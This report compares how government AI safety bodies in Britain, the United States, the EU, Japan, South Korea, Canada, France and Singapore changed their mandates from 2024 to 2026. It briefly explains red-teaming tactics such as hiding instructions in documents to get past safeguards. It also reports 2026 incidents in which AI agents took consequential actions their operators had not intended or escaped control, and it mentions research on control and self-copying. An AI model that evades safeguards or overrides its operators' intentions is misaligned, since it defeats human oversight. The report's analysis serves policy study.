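# How the mandates of government AI safety bodies changed in the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada and other countries, 2024 to 2026

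## The bodies compared and what each was set up to do

An AI safety body is a government institute or office that tests advanced AI, studies its risks or advises on them, and some also enforce the law. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and within about fifteen months the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France each had one. Australia, India and others came later. In 2025 the British and American governments renamed theirs and shifted their focus to security and competitiveness, which raised the question of whether the others would do the same.

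To judge how a body changed, we need to know what it was originally set up to do. A body's mandate is the task that a statute, decree, cabinet plan or minister sets for it. Mission drift is a lasting shift in the body's actual work away from the risks its founders wanted it to address, with or without a change to the mandate.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration there on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general models of the time. The signatories worried that people would misuse such models, particularly in cyberattacks and biotechnology. They also worried about loss of control, where an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. Because cyberattacks were a concern from the start, a body that tests for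 that risk today has not necessarily changed its focus.

Britain turned an existing task force into its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. The US Commerce Department announced an institute the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Japan followed in February 2024. Canada launched its institute in November 2024, and the OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) traces it directly to commitments Canada made at Bletchley.

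At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their institutes. The resulting network of ten members, since renamed, first met that November. The EU's member, the AI Office, has a different origin from the others. The European Commission created it mainly to carry out the AI Act, which European institutions had been negotiating since 2021, well before anyone planned a summit.

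### Evaluations and red-teaming

Most of these bodies evaluate AI models, or want to. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers pick a risk, write tasks that would reveal it, and run the model on those tasks, usually many times. They then score the results against an earlier model, a human expert or a threshold fixed in advance. According to *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, ZDNet Korea, 2026), the technical staff at South Korea's institute run models themselves to test whether the models can assist a cyberattack, whether they give out dangerous biological information, and whether a user can get around the developer's safeguards.

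Red-teaming is a method for answering that last question, in which testers act as attackers. They might rephrase a request that the model refused, or hide an instruction inside a document, and they keep trying until the model does something its developer meant to prevent. A fixed set of tasks gives scores that testers can compare across models. Red-teaming is better at finding failures that nobody thought to include in the task set, but when it finds none, that may only mean that the testers were not very skilled.

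Both kinds of test have become harder to run as models have started to act as agents, which use software and outside services to finish a job. The Korean institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, described the problem in a November interview with 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. Testers learn little from fixed questions about what an agent will do, so they have to watch it work through a whole task in a simulated environment. In a hacking test, they follow the model from its search for a weakness until it reaches its target. Longer tasks and repeated runs need more computing power. The director added that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and English, which is one reason for a country to run its own tests even when others have published theirs.

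### Three types of body

Testing a model before its release requires the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. The bodies differ most on this point.

Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore have technical institutes with no powers over companies. The director of South Korea's institute said it neither licenses nor stops releases. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. The institute cannot count on companies giving it access for evaluations, so the director wants to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. According to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute assists the government with research, evaluation methods and standards, and works under directives from the Cabinet Office and the ministries. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with the American developer Anthropic in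 October 2025. Canada's institute is part of the industry department, and the OECD lists its activities as testing advanced models, developing test methods and coordinating with other countries. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The British and American bodies also belong in this group, since both have relied on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models.

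France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) coordinates four existing organisations: the testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government unit with expertise in digital regulation (LNE, 2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security leads INESIA together with the Directorate General for Enterprise. INESIA's missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, secure advanced models, and support regulation. The expertise stays with the members, and LNE alone counted more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in the years before INESIA opened.

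Japan's institute is similar in some ways. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, five research organisations are its partners, and about a dozen ministries and agencies have a say in its policy. It describes itself as a "virtual organization" and admits that its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

The EU AI Office is the only regulator among the bodies compared. It supervises general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many tasks and be built into other firms' products. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information and access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. But the Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related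 to AI Act obligations*, and reserves these powers for cases where talks fail. Of the six units listed on the Commission's page *European AI Office*, one handles regulation and compliance, one handles AI safety, and the other four work on robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for social benefit.

### How many people work there

Published staff counts conflict, largely because they cover different groups of people. In March 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute reported about 30 full-time and part-time staff of its own. It also gave about 60 for the American body, 200 for the British one and 60 for the EU AI Office, without saying who those three counts included. In September 김 published figures from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a member of South Korea's National Assembly. They list 34 staff for the United States, with 80 planned; 31 for Japan, with 60 planned for this year and about 200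 in the long run; and about 200 for Britain, more than 100 of them technical.

The Korean figure in the same article, six, covers only the people who technically evaluate models. They belong to an evaluation department of seven, whose other member handles law and norms, and the department is only part of the institute. The closest British counterpart is therefore the 100 or more technical staff, and the gap is very large even though some of those staff probably do research other than evaluation.

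The Korean article puts the staff of the United States body at 34, while the Japanese source puts it at 60. The Korean number appears in a passage about evaluation personnel, so it may leave out managers and policy staff whom the Japanese number includes. People may also have left between the two counts. Neither source gives enough detail to explain the difference.

The Japanese institute's figure of 60 for the EU is far too low as a total. The European Commission's page puts the AI Office's staff at more than 125. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a 2026 reply to a member of the European Parliament in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, put the total at more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. The closest figure to 60 is in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act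 Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, which gives 71 people in the compliance and safety units combined. The institute may have used an earlier count of those two units, but nothing in its report confirms this or rules it out.

Press figures for the Office vary for similar reasons. Just before enforcement began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only the unit that evaluates models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a New York Times figure of about 40 people for the safety unit. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported 38 additional people. If these are the roughly 40 extra posts that Politis expects to open during 2027, they had not been filled when the powers took effect in August.

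The Office has also grown more slowly than the Commission intended. In May 2024, the Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff once it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About six months before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, it had around 85 staff, with only about 30 assigned to implementing the AI Act, according to an opinion piece in the European Business Review. The Office seems to have reached its planned size roughly two years late.

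| Body | Founded | Host | Legal basis | Powers over developers | Latest staff figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute (originally AI Safety Institute) | November 2023 | Science and technology ministry | Government decision | None; agreements with developers | About 200, over 100 of them technical |
| United States: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (originally AI Safety Institute) | November 2023 | NIST, Commerce Department | Commerce Department decision | None; agreements with developers | 34 or about 60, depending on the source |
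| EU: AI Office | January 2024; at work from June 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision; AI Act | Information, model access, fines, withdrawal | More than 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | None | 31 |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | None | — |
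| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision; AI Basic Act since January 2026 | None | 6 technical evaluators (one department only) |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Industry department | Government decision | None | — |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | Defence and security secretariat, with the enterprise directorate | Government decision; no new legal entity | None of its own | — (four member organisations) |

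### Safety, security and competitiveness

Governments describe the work of these bodies in three main ways, and most mission texts mix them.

Under a safety framing, the task is to prevent harm from AI, including misuse, malfunction and loss of control. The OECD says Canada's institute evaluates advanced models "to identify and characterise safety risks". Under a security framing, the task is to protect the state and the public from attacks and hostile use, such as hacking or weapons. LNE describes France's INESIA as "dedicated to ensuring national security in the AI domain" and adds public trust as a further aim. Under a competitiveness framing, the task is to help national industry build, sell and adopt AI. The European Commission lists encouraging ecosystems of trustworthy AI "to enhance the EU's competitiveness and economic growth" among the tasks of the AI Office, which is a regulator.

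When the Commission presented the Office in May 2024, the Law Society of Ireland reported that the Office would foster research and innovation as well as apply the AI Act. A similar sentence in a 2026 document is therefore not proof that the mandate has drifted. The balance between those jobs could have changed since then, but staff, money and published work are better evidence of that than a mission statement.

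What counts as drift also depends on the type of body. An institute without enforcement powers can drift only in what it chooses to test, what it publishes and whom it serves. If no statute fixes its tasks, a minister can redirect it without asking parliament. The AI Office is formally harder to redirect, because the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the AI Act in public. Its practice could still drift under an unchanged law, for example if it never opened a case or moved its engineers into the units that promote AI. INESIA has little work of its own, so drift there would appear in the priorities of the two offices that lead it and of its four members. Security work in 2026 fits INESIA's original purpose, which included national security.

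The Japan AI Safety Institute defines AI safety broadly, as a state in which people maintain safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency to limit physical, psychological and economic risks from the use of AI. The definition does not include loss of control. A guide from the institute that helps companies manage the quality of their data therefore fits its definition of safety, whereas the same guide from the British institute would look like a change of focus.

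## How to tell whether a mandate has drifted, with the United States and Britain as the measure

Mission drift means that an institute has moved away from a job its founders gave it. A few quiet months or a minister's speech is not enough to count as drift.

Of the other changes that can look like drift, the most common is a new task added to the old ones. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, it also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the team's research would include how to stop abusers from making child sexual abuse images with AI. A team like this moves an institute away from its earlier work only if it takes staff or money from that work, so the test for drift is whether the older work shrank.

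A body may also shift its effort because the risks have changed. When the British government listed the institute's first testing priorities in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it said they were likely to expand. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. An institute that tests for hacking more often as these abilities grow is adapting to a changed risk.

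Sometimes only the wording of a mandate changes. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mission statement opens with the same sentence as in June 2025, except that "SI" has replaced "AI" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

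The reverse, drift under an unchanged name and list of tasks, is the hardest kind to notice from outside.

### Seven indicators

Published comparisons of these bodies help establish the starting point. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with shared features. It compared them with similar bodies in the EU, Canada, France and Singapore, using features such as whether a body was a technical government institution with a clear mandate. It could therefore include the EU's AI Office, although that body's name does not mention safety. Araujo warned that a broad description can miss what is particular to individual institutes, and called the study a "simplified snapshot rather than a timeless prescription". It works well as a baseline for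 2024, but it was not designed to measure change.

Budgets are as hard to compare as names. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a think tank's comparison of the institutes by role and funding, lists the French budget as "unclear". The 37 million US dollars it lists for Singapore was setup funding from 2022 for the research centre that hosts the institute, two years before the centre took on that role. The figure is therefore not comparable to another country's annual budget.

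Since each measure can mislead on its own, the comparison of countries uses seven of them together.

| Indicator | What to look at | How it can mislead | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Old and new titles | The work may stay the same under a new title, or change under an old one | Very low |
| Legal mandate | Statute, decree or ministerial decision, and any powers over developers | Many bodies have no statute, and officials may never use the powers they have | High for a statute, low for a ministerial decision |
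| Stated mission | The tasks listed at the founding and now | Governments write these texts partly for voters, companies and allies | Low |
| Range of risks tested | Research agenda and evaluations, above all whether loss of control stays in | A risk can stay on the list when nobody works on it | High to add a risk, low to drop one |
| Staff and money | Headcount and budget, alone and beside spending to promote AI | Counts cover different groups of people, and announcements may cover different periods | High to increase, low to cut |
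| Published work | Test results, research, tools and guidance, by subject | Some results are too dangerous to publish, and a long list of papers may contain little | Moderate to keep up, low to stop |
| Consequences | Whether developers fix faults and ministers act on findings | Much of this happens in private, and a minister may cite a finding to support a decision already made | High |

A minister can quickly change a name or a mission statement. Hiring specialists and building tests for a new risk takes years, and a developer that delays a release because of a finding loses money. A government that only wanted to send a signal would be unlikely to accept either the work or the losses, so staffing, tests and delayed releases deserve more weight than names and mission statements.

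Building a research team is expensive, but a government can close one cheaply and without announcing it. Growing work on a risk is therefore good evidence that a body has not drifted away from it. When work stops, the cause could be drift, but it could also be a vacancy, a budget dispute or a new secrecy policy, so other indicators are needed to identify the cause.

### The two renamings

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He said it would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change," and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

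The founding texts only partly support them. The 2023 policy paper gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and put both safety and security in scope. But one of its four testing priorities was societal impacts, including biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* covered risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The 2025 announcement dropped part of this range, saying the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

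Kyle (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, saying that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias. These included the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. The government as a whole may still have been working on bias, but the institute had lost a task its founders gave it. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, criticised the change, saying the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'" (UKAuthority, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*).

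The United States broke more openly with its earlier mandate. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the original office as working to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its replacement and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the new center would be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

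The department kept testing among the center's duties. The center was to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and look for backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone has planted) in AI from rival countries. But the department also gave it jobs that have little to do with preventing harm: tracking international AI competition and the adoption of foreign systems, helping secure American dominance of technical standards, and opposing foreign regulation that Washington considered burdensome.

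American observers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Lutnick's text gave some support to both readings, because it kept the evaluations but added reasons for doing them. The texts of 2025 could not show which reasons would take priority.

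By March 2026, the balance was clearer. In a presentation to outside advisers, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center:

- the adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- an international environment that supports the adoption of American AI
- strategic competition with China
- the secure deployment of American AI
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

None of the five areas is specifically about evaluating dangerous capabilities, though such evaluations could fit under secure deployment. Two are about getting more people to use American AI.

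Britain also wants its companies and public services to adopt AI, and the 2023 paper already argued that safer systems would lead to more adoption. But Britain keeps the job of promoting AI outside its institute, while in Washington the Commerce Department made the same small office that tests the models responsible for adoption and competition too. The British institute grew out of a task force that had also looked for new uses of AI in the public sector and worked to strengthen the country's AI capabilities. Those jobs stayed in the ministry when the task force became an institute (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). A separate Sovereign AI unit negotiated the partnership with Anthropic that the government announced in February 2025 to help grow the economy.

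The legal mandate hardly changed in either country, so the two bodies look almost identical on this indicator even though they have moved in different directions. Neither body had a statute that fixed its tasks, so in each case one minister's decision was enough to redirect it. The British government stated in 2023 that its institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still has no legal power to make companies hand over models.

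### Whether loss of control stayed in

Loss of control is the most useful single risk to follow. An institute can justify testing AI systems for hacking ability or help with weapons as either safety or security work, and companies want protection from attackers too. With loss of control, the danger comes from the system itself and may involve no attacker, so a government that cared only about hostile states and criminals would have little reason to keep it in the mandate.

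In 2023 the British government planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves without help, or adapt when people tried to intervene. Kyle kept this work in 2025. The letter to the committee warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country could not safely ignore this.

The AI Security Institute now gives seven areas as examples of its research, and three of them concern this risk, which was one of four testing priorities in 2023. Alignment researchers study how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to improve that. Control researchers assume that a system may be somewhat misaligned and look for ways to oversee it anyway. Work on autonomy covers whether a system can conduct AI research, copy itself, manipulate people or otherwise escape control.

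Britain's AI Security Institute also still studies manipulation and persuasion, which were part of its societal impacts priority in 2023, under the heading of human influence. Alongside its work on cyberattacks, it features a large study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people. The institute does not list bias or discrimination. It has drifted on those two subjects, because its founders included them and a minister permanently removed them. Its work on loss of control has grown, so it has not drifted on that subject.

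In his statement, Lutnick said the American center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not mention loss of control. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but "demonstrable" seems meant to exclude fears that officials considered speculative, and in June 2025 many people saw loss of control that way.

That has become harder to do since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute all reported incidents in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Narayan told Parliament that in each case people had set the task, and the agent had decided alone how to carry it out over hours or days. The American center could now test for such actions as a demonstrable risk without any change to the 2025 wording of its mandate.

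NIST appears to have started work on problems related to loss of control. It has announced key practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems, when a system can cause trouble before any customer has used it. But guidance on incidents is a much smaller commitment than a research programme on why systems escape control and how to prevent it.

The center's other recent work stays close to the risks that Lutnick named. It has asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark that helps agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Scale produced it through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).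 There is little reason to think that the United States has abandoned its original focus on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks.

### Staff and money

The AI Safety Institute's third progress report says that in early 2024 the British institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It now has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Some of that growth came before the name change, but the government has not used the new name to hide cuts.

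In October 2026 the British government added £120 million for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The effect on the institute depends on how many years the money has to last. Over three years it would add £40 million a year, about 60% of the present budget.

EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counted £621 million in itemised AI spending in the same package, of which £415 million went to four security programmes. The institute's £120 million is about 19% of the itemised total and twice the extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. The other £295 million for security went to work on biological threats and national cyber defence. A country can spend much more on "AI security" without giving any of it to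 the people who test AI models, so a budget heading is poor evidence of whether a mandate has drifted.

One package also leaves out earlier commitments, such as the institute's priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. If the whole programme counts as promotion, because it also serves other researchers, Britain spends far more on promoting AI than on testing it. The gap is smaller if part of the programme counts as support for the institute. Any ratio of safety spending to promotion spending depends on such choices, so comparing the ratio across years, with the same items included, is more informative than looking at a single year.

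The American center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It also has fewer staff. A small budget is a weak sign of drift unless it has fallen since the center was founded. But it limits what the center can do, especially now that its tasks include industry liaison, standards, and competition with China as well as testing.

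The US agency's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. A long vacancy can weaken an institute even if nobody decides to change its mission, which is one reason to be careful about inferring intent from reduced output.

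### Published work and its effects

The British institute still publishes results on named models. It recently compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Findings like this can help ministers judge how long a dangerous capability will stay in the hands of a few companies.

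The Associated Press reported in November that the US center has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had started asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The center still publishes drafts and guidance, including the documents on uplift and incidents. Guidance helps others run tests, but it does not show how a particular model performed. The missing reports are a serious loss for anyone outside the government, and the center stopped releasing them without a new mandate.

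Testing appears to have expanded. In 2026 the center agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These agreements built on earlier partnerships that the center had renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives. Because the center has more access but publishes fewer results, the government may know more about these models than it did in 2024, while everyone else learns less.

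It is harder to tell whether anyone acts on the findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Ministers use its work in Parliament, as Narayan did with the figures on cyber tasks. The institute also wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and his office published the letter the next day. This at least shows that the institute's advice reaches the top of the government.

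Britain's AI safety body cannot force a company to do anything. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the gaps in British oversight of AI, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop. Britain's knowledge of the risks has grown much faster than its ability to act on them. The arrangement was the same in 2023, so this is a weakness of the original design, not evidence of drift.

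Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the American center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the center could gain influence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. The British institute is not independent either, since it is a directorate within a ministry. But it publishes enough for outsiders to notice if its conclusions start to follow the government's wishes, and the American center currently does not.

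Indicators that take money or effort to change distinguish the two countries much better than the bodies' names do. Britain has moved away from bias and speech, kept working on the other risks its body was founded to address, and funded more work on loss of control. The United States still tests for weapons and cyberattack risks, but it now does so alongside work for industry and has stopped publishing results. The evidence that the American mandate has drifted is strong for mission and published work, but weaker for the range of risks covered, because the center's current testing is mostly not public.

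### A yardstick that moved in September 2026

Most comparisons with the "American turn" refer to the June 2025 renaming. Since then, the United States has changed course again, and the center is no longer the main place to look for its AI safety policy.

On 29 September 2026, the day of the order on "super intelligence", six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. They accepted voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The president himself asked for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

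Days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force is to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

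These steps brought safety back into American policy after reports of AI systems that had escaped their makers' control. They also gave much of the responsibility to intelligence officials and the companies, while the technical center remained small and without a permanent director. Judging the American mandate therefore requires looking at both the center and the accord, because the center alone doesn't reflect the renewed concern about safety, and the accord alone might suggest that the government had rebuilt its capacity to test models.

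Another country could follow the United States in at least two ways. It could give its testing body the job of helping industry, as Washington did in June 2025. Or it could leave that body's job unchanged and ask companies to check themselves, supervised by the security services, which is closer to the US arrangement of late 2026. Following Britain would mean dropping work on social harms, working more closely with the security services, and spending more on the most severe risks, including loss of control.

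## What the names of these bodies say, and the renaming of the international network

Britain and the United States each renamed their own institute in 2025. That December, the international network of AI safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its title, a decision that involved Japan, South Korea, Canada, France, Singapore and the EU as well. A title is easy to change, so we need to compare the new one with what the members wrote and tested before and after they adopted it.

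### From San Francisco to San Diego

The Network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The American institute was its first chair. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members described themselves as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". They planned to work on four things:

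- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common best practices for testing, possibly with joint tests
- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results
- the inclusion of countries in all regions and at all levels of development

In the statement, the members did not name a specific danger, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The funding announced at the launch was for one risk, synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, sound and text. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024), governments and philanthropies pledged more than $11 million for research on limiting its use in fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse material.

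The name lasted just over a year. The American center hosted the Network's directors in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. On 8 December, Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A draft document they had seen attributed the change to a "re-focus" of the Network's priorities. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), confirmed the new name and named Britain as the Network's coordinator. Members later began using the acronym NAAIMES.

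In Yoo's *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (2025), the head of South Korea's institute said the members mainly wanted to update their priorities after a year of rapid changes in AI. Yoo also reported that Britain had led the calls to drop the old label. Britain had already replaced "safety" in its own institute's name, and the push did not come from Washington, at least publicly.

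### What the members wrote before and after

In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed in San Diego in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (UK AISI, 2026). The table compares this document with the two earlier texts.

| Aim or risk | Mission statement, November 2024 | Announcement, December 2025 | Consensus document, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety as the purpose | Yes | Only in the old name | Only in the old name |
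| Risks of advanced AI | A main subject of research | Not mentioned | An open question about method |
| Particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or loss of control | None named | None named | None named |
| Best practices for testing | One of four priorities | Main aim | Main subject |
| Joint tests | A possible activity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Countries at all levels of development | One of four priorities | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
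| Languages and cultures | Yes | Not mentioned | One of eight points of agreement |
| Public trust | Needed to address risks | Needed for adoption | Needed for adoption |
| Wider adoption of AI | No, but "responsible innovation" | Yes | Yes |

The reason for testing changed the most. In 2024 the members wanted to understand and reduce risks. The British announcement a year later presented evaluation as a way to build trust, so that more people would adopt AI and the economy would gain jobs and business opportunities. The 2024 statement also mentioned trust, but as a condition for dealing with the risks, along with safety and security.

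Risk came up again in February as a question of method. The participants in San Diego had not settled whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the property under test could lead to harm in the real world. A high score on a chemistry benchmark shows only that an AI model knows chemistry. To build a risk model, testers also have to explain who might use that knowledge, for what purpose, and which obstacles the AI model would remove for them. Some participants pointed out that not every evaluation measures risk. That is true in general, but it is surprising that the institutes left the question open, since most of them were set up to understand risks.

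The eight points of agreement are sound but general. They include setting clear objectives, letting others repeat the work, estimating uncertainty and checking results for errors. They apply both to measuring how well a model helps with a cyberattack and to measuring how well it answers customers' emails.

### The joint tests

The Network's early tests had less to do with danger than its old name suggests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first one, which the Network completed in time for its launch in November 2024. They tested Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B on three subjects, none of which is a dangerous capability: general academic knowledge, multilingual ability and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model makes claims that the text it was given does not support. According to NIST, they wanted to learn how to test the same model across countries and languages,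 and one lesson was that small differences in method can affect the results.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which the Network presented in Paris as *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). It was closer to a safety test because it examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

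In the third test, in July 2025, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists all ten members as participants except the United States. American representatives attended the Network's meeting that month, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Over eight months, the tests had moved closer to real harms, and the United States had gone from leading them to not taking part. Both changes happened before the Network was renamed, so the new name cannot have caused them.

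The Network has not published a joint test since. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members in the published tests, of which there were still only three in November 2026. Those three came three and five months apart, and the last was by then sixteen months old. Members may have tested models together without publishing the results, but outsiders have no way to know.

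Adan and colleagues also found that the institutes leading each test were the ones that ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating data to creating tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. The Network had therefore only partly met its 2024 aim of inclusion when it stopped mentioning that aim in its announcements.

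Since the renaming, the members' joint output has mostly been guidance. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), their first guide, came out in July for outside evaluators who help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. Much of the advice concerns capability elicitation, or finding the prompts and settings that bring out the ability a tester wants to measure. The evaluator first tries out ideas on two to five test items, then refines them on about 70–80% of the items. The remaining 20–30% are kept for the final score, so that evaluators can't fit their prompts to the questions used for scoring.

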